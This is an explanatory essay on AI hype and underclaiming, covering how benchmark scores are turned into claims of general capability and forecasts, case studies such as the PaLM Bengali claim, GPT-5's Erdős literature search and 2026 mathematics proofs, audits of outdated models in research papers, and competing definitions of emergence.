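# AI hype in forecasting and the gap between test performance and general capability

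## From a test score to a claim about general ability

AI hype is a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) that is stronger than its evidence supports, whatever the speaker's motive. Underclaiming is the opposite error, saying that AI can do less than the evidence shows. Both are common in forecasts because forecasters often start from test results. A model does well on an exam, someone concludes that it has a general ability, and someone else uses that conclusion to predict what AI will be able to do by a certain date. Even when the exam result is sound, the conclusion can overstate or understate the model's general ability.

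### How developers build and test language models

Most such claims concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable numerical strengths, called weights. During pre-training, developers have the network predict what comes next in a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so no person has to judge which outputs to reward.

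Scaling a model means giving it more weights, data and computing power ("compute"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Developers have also found that a model does better on hard problems if it uses more compute when answering, by writing out intermediate steps first. Most of the evidence for this technique comes from mathematics and programming, and experts disagree about how far the gains extend to other areas.

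A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are scored with an answer key, and others by a program or another language model. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, uses a program. It contains 500 issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) that human developers have already resolved in 12 open-source projects. The AI system receives each issue with the code from before the fix and writes a patch (a change to the code), which is then checked with automated tests. The score is the percentage of issues whose tests pass, so a system that passes the tests for 300 issues scores 60%.

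A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND. Testers then write harder ones, which is one reason scores on the newest tests can look poor while the models are improving.

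### Performance, capability and general capability

Performance is what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions, while capability is what it can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) therefore separates aggregate performance on a fixed set of items from the underlying capability.

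*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a preprint about tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), uses the example of an agent that scores 82%. This score doesn't mean the agent has 82% of the capability the test is meant to measure. Someone would first have to show that the grader's verdicts track that capability, and nobody had done so in a form that allows this conversion for the five widely used benchmark set-ups in the preprint. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

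General capability is capability across many kinds of task, including kinds that weren't used in training or testing. Experts use the idea in different ways. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for an explicit theory of capability in AI evaluation, notes that general intelligence can mean high performance across diverse tasks or the ability to accumulate skills and recombine them. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second. If its developers trained it for law, medicine and programming one after another, it could do well at all three and still be hopeless at a trade it wasn't trained for.

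Adding subjects to a test isn't enough to prove that a model has general ability. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence so far fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, high marks in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that a model has a general capability, but they also fit the hypothesis that it does well on short tasks in familiar formats that overlap with its training data. Changing the test's format might help distinguish between these hypotheses, but adding a fifth subject in the same format won't.

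Correlation between tests is better evidence of general ability than the number of subjects covered. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac, who compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others, with a strong general factor behind the scores. This supports generality, at least for those models and tests, but the pattern may not be stable. Krakauer's later analysis of four benchmarks found that a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps) arrived. Krakauer calls the result preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor.

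### Five steps from a score to a forecast

Most public claims about AI ability rest on some stretch of the following inference. The software benchmark serves as the example.

1. A score on given items: the model's patches passed the tests for 300 of these 500 issues.
2. Success on new items of the same kind: the model would pass about 60% of further issues, if someone selected and graded them in the same way.
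3. The ability that gives the benchmark its name: the model can do software engineering, the "SWE" in SWE-bench.
4. Success in open-ended work: the model could handle issues as they arrive in a live project, including the vague ones.
5. Ability at a future date: a model of 2030 will do a software engineer's job.

If a model scores 60% on this benchmark, can it resolve 60% of real issues? *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, opens with nearly the same question. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted to a project.) The title suggests that the real figure is lower, but not how much lower, or whether the model, the grader or the test conditions account for the gap.

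Each step needs its own evidence, and Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for two neighboring steps may still not support the pair. Write Warr(*C*) for "inference *C* has enough support for its intended use". Then

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

where $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that runs $C_1$ first and $C_2$ after it. He illustrates this with invented figures from legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the questions come with the relevant texts. Suppose also that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that looks up cases by itself. It sounds as if the reviewed memos must be excellent. But if the product overlooks a decisive case in 20% of memos, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the finished memos are defective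 and both original figures remain true.

The chain can break even when the two studies cover the same systems and the same drafts. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of its draft, and *Z* the state of the memo after review. A prediction of *Z* from *B* requires

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\, P(D=d \mid B).$$

A study of lawyers' reviews supplies $P(Z \mid D)$, which does not condition on the benchmark score, *B*. Using it in place of $P(Z \mid D, B)$ is safe if the score makes no difference to the review once the state of the draft is known. It fails if, for example, high-scoring systems make more fluent mistakes and reviewers trust them more. The forecast is then too optimistic about the systems at the top of the ranking.

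*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* is a conceptual paper, but *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, found empirically that one inference can fail while another holds up. It checked its own capability scale with preregistered tests. The inference from score to capability failed, because benchmarks behaved differently for models released after a benchmark's publication, which could have seen the items, than for earlier models. The extrapolation test passed, as capability rose with release date across 757 models (rank correlation 0.88) and tracked two outside criteria. Removing the six suspect benchmarks out of ten barely changed the order of the models (the two rankings correlated at 0.998), but it halved the median estimate of how steeply price rises with capability. A scale can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring how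 far apart they are, which forecasts usually need.

### Errors in both directions

Hype and underclaiming can enter at any of the five steps, beginning with the score itself. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that roughly 5% to 10% of the items in SWE-bench Verified are invalid. It also points out that a patch can pass the tests but introduce bugs they don't cover, which would make the score too high. A faulty test that rejects a correct patch makes the score too low.

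A model may score well on a test because its training data contained the test items or close equivalents, a problem known as contamination. If it has memorized the answers, it will do worse on new questions of the same kind. Less well known is that a test can also understate a model's ability. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes test sets whose writers kept only the questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a set however good it is. A careful human could also score zero on a set made up of questions they got wrong, since people disagree about many of the answers. Bowman found papers that cited results from such sets as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions were chosen.

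Errors in claims about a named ability are harder to notice, because the name can suggest more than the test measured. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that researchers developed predictive benchmarks to replace grand claims about general intelligence with narrow, well-defined problems. People now cite benchmark scores to support those grand claims. The paper argues that the more abstract a conclusion is, the stronger the evidence it needs. This applies to negative conclusions too. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but objects to later papers that cited it as evidence of how badly models perform at language tasks, because it makes no prediction about their performance.

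Reynolds gives an example from open-ended work. Vendors claimed that their legal research tools were free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. People who underclaim at this step often mistake slow adoption for inability. Bengio and colleagues note that medical AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and physician training. The absence of such a system from a local hospital is therefore very weak evidence that it can't diagnose.

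Forecasts also depend on what is being predicted. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Confusing the two produces a 69-year error, toward hype if the earlier date is used for full automation and toward underclaiming if the later date is used for outperforming humans. Citing outdated failures can also mislead. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding distracting sentences could lower a reading-comprehension system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Those models are now obsolete, but the habit of citing old results this way still matters.

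### When the test set-up causes the failure

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and effort used to get a system's best performance. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding). A score always depends on the harness and elicitation as well as the model, and the same model can do much better or worse when either changes. For instance, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once testers prompted them to work step by step. A tester who hadn't thought of that prompt would have reported that the models couldn't add large numbers.

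METR does not claim that its study of software patches shows a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Its agents had one attempt each in a single harness, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems.

It is much harder to establish that a system can't do something than that it can. One legitimate success on an unseen problem shows that the system can solve that problem, while a failure shows only that it didn't solve it with the prompt, tools and time it was given. But people can blame any failure on a poor set-up, and this only becomes a serious argument when someone produces a better one. Ordinary users don't spend weeks tuning prompts, so a laboratory's best score may be a poor guide to the results they will get.

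### Four views of the evidence

Four views recur in arguments over AI hype, and a person can hold more than one of them. One is that large models gain new general abilities as developers scale them, sometimes suddenly enough to be called "emergent", a much-disputed label. Another is that the apparent leaps come largely from measurement and wording, and that many would look gradual under a different scoring rule or in a more careful description. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are.

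On a third view, the abilities are real but reliability and adoption lag behind them, and forecasters go wrong by treating a successful demonstration as if it were reliable, widespread use. The last view is that underclaiming is the greater danger. Bowman gives two reasons for this. First, people who find a system useful will stop listening to critics who call it useless, even when those critics warn of real harms. Second, a society that underrates today's systems can't prepare for the next ones.

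## How papers, companies and the press word their claims

People rarely write out all five steps from a score to a forecast. They usually use a single verb instead, saying that a program "understands" stories, a model "taught itself" a language, or AI "solved" a problem. Researchers were complaining about this kind of wording decades before today's chatbots.

### Names borrowed from the mind

In the classic complaint, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott scolded his own field for "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers only hope their code does. Someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what they needed to prove, and McDermott thought they would fool themselves first. His remedy was to rename the routine G0034 and then try to convince people that it understands anything. The code runs exactly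 as before, so if it now seems less convincing, the difference must be due to the name. He also objected to the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a more honest one.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized researchers for giving parts of their models suggestive names such as "thought vectors" and a "consciousness prior". They also objected to loose claims of human-level results, using the example of a skin cancer classifier that its developers described as "dermatologist-level". The classifier sorted test images much like the ones it had learned from, while a dermatologist has to deal with whatever problems patients bring. Even if the classifier made as few errors on the images as a dermatologist, it still couldn't do the dermatologist's job.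 Lipton and Steinhardt didn't want to ban suggestive words altogether, but they worried that once a loaded word has a technical meaning, later authors must either repeat it or confuse their readers by changing it.

McDermott's test also works on dismissive names. "Autocomplete" is a fair description of how developers pre-train a language model. But if you rename the model G0034, you can't infer from its pre-training which problems it is unable to solve.

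### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS program *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI system had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language it supposedly hadn't been trained to know. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that after very little prompting in Bengali the model could translate all of it. The program called this property "emergent", a word that has a narrower technical meaning in research.

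Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's own paper on the model, PaLM. The paper lists Bengali as about 0.026% of the training data. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so that share is roughly 200 million tokens. With that much Bengali in its training data, the model did not pick up an unknown language from a few prompts.

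A Google spokesperson then defended a smaller claim, that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate. This is much more defensible and still impressive if true, but it needs a qualification. Google researchers later found over 30 million translation pairs, across at least 44 languages, that had been accidentally included in PaLM's training data. They found that these pairs mattered a good deal for translation by smaller models and less for larger ones. So PaLM did generalize, from a lot of Bengali text and some stray translations to translating on request. Viewers of *60 Minutes* weren't told about this training data, so PaLM seemed to have generalized much further than it had.

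### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others, all open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he didn't know about, in which people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

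OpenAI had a decent result about literature search and announced it as a result about mathematical discovery. Much of the trouble came from the word "found", which can mean either "worked out" or "located". A reader who sees "found solutions" next to "previously unsolved" will assume the solutions were worked out. The search was still useful, because old results can sit in obscure journals under different terminology, and a tool that finds them saves mathematicians time.

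### The mathematics announcements of 2026

AI models did produce new mathematics soon after this episode. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a decades-old Erdős conjecture, according to The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for nearly a century.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", with some part of the fluid reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI said that a flow can blow up if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, a version of the problem that Clay's official statement allows.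 Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that OpenAI said the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

Headlines about OpenAI's claimed proof of a Millennium Prize problem differed in how certain they sounded. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, stated the result as fact and credited AI, though its summary line credited "mathematicians at OpenAI". Conover (2026) hedged with "may" in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and Howlett attributed the claim to the company in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta's headline has held up best on whether the proof is correct. OpenAI had also written the proof in Lean, a programming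 language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and the code compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct.

The mathematicians who spoke to NPR also complained that the 166-page paper is close to unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting but doesn't teach much as it stands. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, also signed a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help review and explain new results, but the group has no say in how fast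 the company pursues them.

It is harder to settle who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been getting close to a solution with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it started its own effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster suspects the company knew more about his approach than it has admitted, and he says it pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, and its researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reported. Buckmaster has described only circumstantial evidence of a leak. But the claim that "AI solved it" omits that, even by OpenAI's account, the company started when it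 did because other people seemed to be succeeding.

### Gebru and Bender's critique

Two weeks after the announcement, Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the computational linguist Emily M. Bender published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) in *MIT Technology Review*, attacking the whole run of claims. They describe a pattern in which a company makes a grand announcement, the press repeats it, and experts' later, less flattering findings get far less coverage. Their mathematical example is an earlier OpenAI press release about Astra, its newest model. The release stunned mathematicians at first, but they later realized that the results weren't as new as they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. Gebru and Bender also object to phrases like "rogue model", which make the software sound powerful while shifting blame from the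 company to its product.

Gebru and Bender's best argument explains why AI companies like mathematics and programming so much. People see both as peaks of human intellect, so success there looks like evidence of a machine that can do anything. Computers can also check answers in both fields, which makes models easier to tune there than elsewhere. Gebru and Bender are right that this weakens the inference from mathematics to general ability, because work such as running a hospital ward has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs.

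They're less convincing about the mathematics itself. They ask whether the public is watching a series of breakthroughs or just marketing, but a company can market a real breakthrough. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster was furious with OpenAI but still wrote that what mattered most was that one mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month. His comment weakens the case that it's all marketing.

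Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists treat employees of AI companies as authorities on the technology's future because they build it, whether they are selling it or predicting doom. The companies have a clear commercial incentive to exaggerate. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

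### The Riemann proof and what people made of it

On November 20, 2026, two months after Gebru and Bender's essay, Alpöge made a much bigger claim. He posted a four-page note that said "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". The hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems, is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof only as Lean code because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

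Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of formal mathematics, described their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later. Experts had already vetted the library's own statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code, two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the vetted statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

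This is about as good as evidence for an AI claim gets, yet people both overstated and understated it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified after the two communities had certified it. The Clay institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), but one can infer little about the proof from that label. The institute considers a prize only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

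Forecasters had also been too pessimistic. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and a month before the proof, Terence Tao, perhaps the world's most admired mathematician, suggested that humans and AI might prove it by 2050.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could soon outperform the best humans in nearly every field. He didn't mention the number theory proof, but Common Dreams read the post as a reaction to it. Wang may have had other reasons for his view, but a proof in number theory isn't enough to support a claim about nearly every field.

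Even the narrower claim that Claude can prove famous conjectures is hard to assess. Alpöge steered the research toward a promising approach, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has given the only account of who did what, and IBTimes Australia noted that he didn't say which version of Claude he used. OpenAI gave more detail about its Navier–Stokes run, but it used an internal model that wasn't available to customers. Ordinary subscribers can't tell from either result what their own chatbot will do.

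### Papers that test one model and write about "AI"

Academic papers often leave out the same information, with the opposite effect. A researcher tests a weak or outdated model, finds that it fails, and reports that "AI" can't do the task. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. Even if it does, it is too broad a term for a finding about one chatbot.

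Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, tried to measure how common this is. They searched a large database of academic papers for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, which gave them 112,303 records, and kept the 18,574 that evaluated a model. They then placed the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. If a paper tested model *m* at time *t*, its distance from the frontier is

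$$\text{gap} = \max_{k \in A(t)} \mathrm{ECI}(k) - \mathrm{ECI}(m),$$

where *A*(*t*) is the set of models publicly available at the time.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a major version and a model tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. The gap is growing by about 4 points a year. Some of it comes from testing old models, and some from testing the cheaper version of a model when a stronger one was available. Settings also matter, but authors rarely report them. They disclosed whether reasoning was switched on in only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models.

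Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, after a statistical correction, that 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about "AI" as a category (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In their hypothetical but plausible example, researchers run a clinical study of GPT-4o mini using a single bare prompt, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. They conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor cannot tell from the headline that the researchers tested only one model in such a limited setup.

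How much could a poor set-up matter? If each of *n* settings retains a fraction *g* of what the best system can do, and the losses are independent, what remains is

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

If nine settings each retain 95% of capability, together they retain $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$ of it, and at 90% each they retain only 0.39. Gringras and Salahshoor's example, which uses figures anchored to a score on SWE-bench Verified, ends up at about 12% of frontier capability. That estimate deserves very little weight because settings interact and can compensate for one another. Gringras and Salahshoor also had to compare different models for four of the factors, which mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of the model.

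The main result, a gap of 10.45 points, also has a serious weakness because it relies mostly on estimated test dates. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers stated when their tests were run. In the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scorable model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may inflate the gap, or authors careful enough to record a date may also choose better models. Either way, the typical paper lags behind the frontier, but 10.45 is only a rough estimate of how far.

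Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions a better model would overturn. There can also be good reasons to test a cheap model. A hospital that is going to use GPT-4o mini needs to know how that model performs, and the mistake is only in generalizing beyond it. The audit also doesn't establish that testing outdated models mostly leads papers to understate what AI can do. Favorable results from one model can just as easily become claims about "AI", and a preregistered test for an asymmetry between favorable and unfavorable findings didn't reject the null hypothesis.

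Gringras and Salahshoor's proposed fix is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how they set it up. Medical journals already have reporting standards for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but none covers the most common kind of study, which tests an existing chatbot on a professional task. Gringras and Salahshoor want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist, and funders to require it and help pay for access to better models. The checklist is still a draft open to public comment, and it can only show what researchers did or didn't report. Researchers could complete all 13 items and still test the wrong model, though readers would then be able to notice.

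### The same problem in research on government

In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) found similar wording in a field where "AI" refers to an even wider range of systems. It can mean a hand-written set of rules for calculating benefits, a statistical model whose workings officials may or may not be able to inspect, a chatbot or an agent. These differences matter to citizens because someone who loses a benefit under a written rule can ask to see the rule, but this doesn't work if the decision came from a model that even experts can't interpret.

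In a sample of recent, highly cited papers, 41% drew more general conclusions than the system they studied could support, and 31% motivated the work with one type of system but studied a different one. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a paper that opens with the dangers of opaque risk scores but then examines a rule-based eligibility calculator, which is not opaque.

The 41% isn't comparable with the 52.5% from *Frontier Lag*. Rystrøm and colleagues judged whether the conclusions went beyond the evidence, while Gringras and Salahshoor counted abstracts that described their findings as being about "AI", whether or not the generalization was justified. Rystrøm and colleagues ask for a technical distinction only if it changes something that matters in government, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision.

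### Underclaiming as a reaction to hype

Samuel Bowman's paper on underclaiming is an early description of what Gringras and Salahshoor later counted. Its examples include outdated reading-comprehension results and test sets built from a model's own errors. Bowman thought researchers played down their field's successes because they were tired of hype and wanted to correct it. Their motives were good, but they ended up making false claims about what the best systems couldn't do.

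Bowman therefore disagrees with Gebru and Bender about which mistake should worry critics most. Gebru and Bender think exaggerated claims let companies set the agenda and escape responsibility. Bowman worries more that critics will lose their audience. This is a prediction, not a measured effect, but it is plausible. For example, a critic who had said in October 2026 that language models can't do original mathematics would have looked wrong in November.

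### How people generalize from one answer

Careful wording has a limited effect, because readers add their own inferences. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). They showed people a question and whether a respondent had answered it correctly, then asked how likely the same respondent was to get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 tasks from two large benchmarks.

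People generalized consistently enough for a computer model to predict their judgments. Participants judged quite well how other humans would do on related questions, but they did much worse with language models. Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly add fractions, but a language model that solves the same problem may add fractions incorrectly.

This matters most when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to you and a wrong one costs you *c*. If you believe the model will be right with probability *p*, you should use it when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, which means

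$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, you'll use the model whenever you think it's more likely right than wrong, but if a mistake does nine times as much harm, you'll use it only when you're at least 90% sure it's right. The accuracy you then get is the model's accuracy on the questions you felt sure about, which may be quite different from its benchmark average.

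Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan found that in these high-stakes cases, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a strong model answer well also trust it on questions it gets wrong, whereas they wouldn't trust an obviously weak model with much. The models in the study are now old, and the participants judged from single answers, while someone who uses a chatbot every day can learn where it tends to fail. But a person who reads that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis is in much the same position as those participants, judging from one correct answer.

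## Emergence and whether abilities appear suddenly

The word "emergent", which *60 Minutes* applied to PaLM's ability in Bengali, has at least four meanings in research on language models. Most often it refers to a sudden jump, where small models fail at a task and larger ones succeed. It can also mean an ability that developers didn't explicitly train, such as legal reasoning in a model that learned to predict text. Sometimes it means little more than that a result surprised people. In the study of complex systems, it means that a system with many parts can now be described as a whole in a new and simpler way.

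Evidence that an ability was untrained, sudden or surprising is often not evidence that it was either of the others. A model can gradually get better at translation without being trained to translate, and a model trained only on addition can suddenly start getting sums right. Surprise depends on what the observer already knew. For example, PaLM's ability in Bengali is much less surprising to someone who has read the list of its training data.

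### Emergence in complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that AI researchers have adopted the word "emergence" but dropped most of its meaning. In the older sense, emergence means that a description of the whole can predict what will happen without tracking the parts, and it doesn't have to be sudden. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking its molecules.

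No single definition has won general acceptance, but Krakauer and colleagues think the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organization, which has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and the new organization needs a new description.
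3. Compression: the system builds compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: it discovers a small "alphabet" of building blocks for encoding the regularities in its data.
5. Generalization: abilities it acquired on one task let it solve different tasks.

They also distinguish two routes to complex behavior. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, near-identical parts follow simple rules and together produce complex structure. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system absorbs a lot of structured information from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do, and learning adjusts each part individually. Complex behavior is less remarkable here because so much complexity went in, and "trained" or "learned"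 may describe it just as well. Justifying the word "emergent" requires looking inside the system and finding the simpler description.

This is why they don't accept a jump in scores as sufficient evidence of emergence. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final control loop, and then work perfectly, but no new property has emerged in their sense. The comparison with freezing water is also loose, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent weights and a huge body of text. The score alone also can't show whether the network has reorganized internally.

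Emergence doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and it appeared to form an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence. They don't consider it proven because another study described the representation as a large collection of heuristics, and there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves.

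Their standard makes sense for a science of neural networks, but forecasters have a different question. A bank worried about AI-written attacks needs to know whether weaker models will show any warning signs before a stronger one can break in. The bank has little reason to care whether the stronger model has a compact internal description. Still, the argument shows that a jump in scores doesn't justify the popular conclusion that a model has gained a new kind of understanding.

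### The 2022 definition and its evidence

Most of the public debate uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that such an ability therefore could not be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores stay near chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance.

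"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" presented eight graphs, covering five model families, in which performance stays near chance in smaller models and rises sharply in larger ones. All used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's parameters (weights) stay fixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The curves for word unscrambling and questions in Persian were similar. Some prompting techniques also helped only in large models. For example, getting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting on math problems only at about 100 billion parameters.

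The graph for TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, deserves less weight than the other seven. Bowman's paper on underclaiming explains that the test's questions were selected adversarially against GPT-3, so GPT-3's failure to rise above chance at any size was partly built into the test.

Three-digit addition is a striking example of an apparent leap in ability. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, taken from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one, with no data point in between. That is nearly four doublings, so a steady gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling would also take accuracy from 8% to 80%. The doubling from 6 to 13 billion added 7 points, so improvement did speed up, but three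 data points can't show whether the change was sudden.

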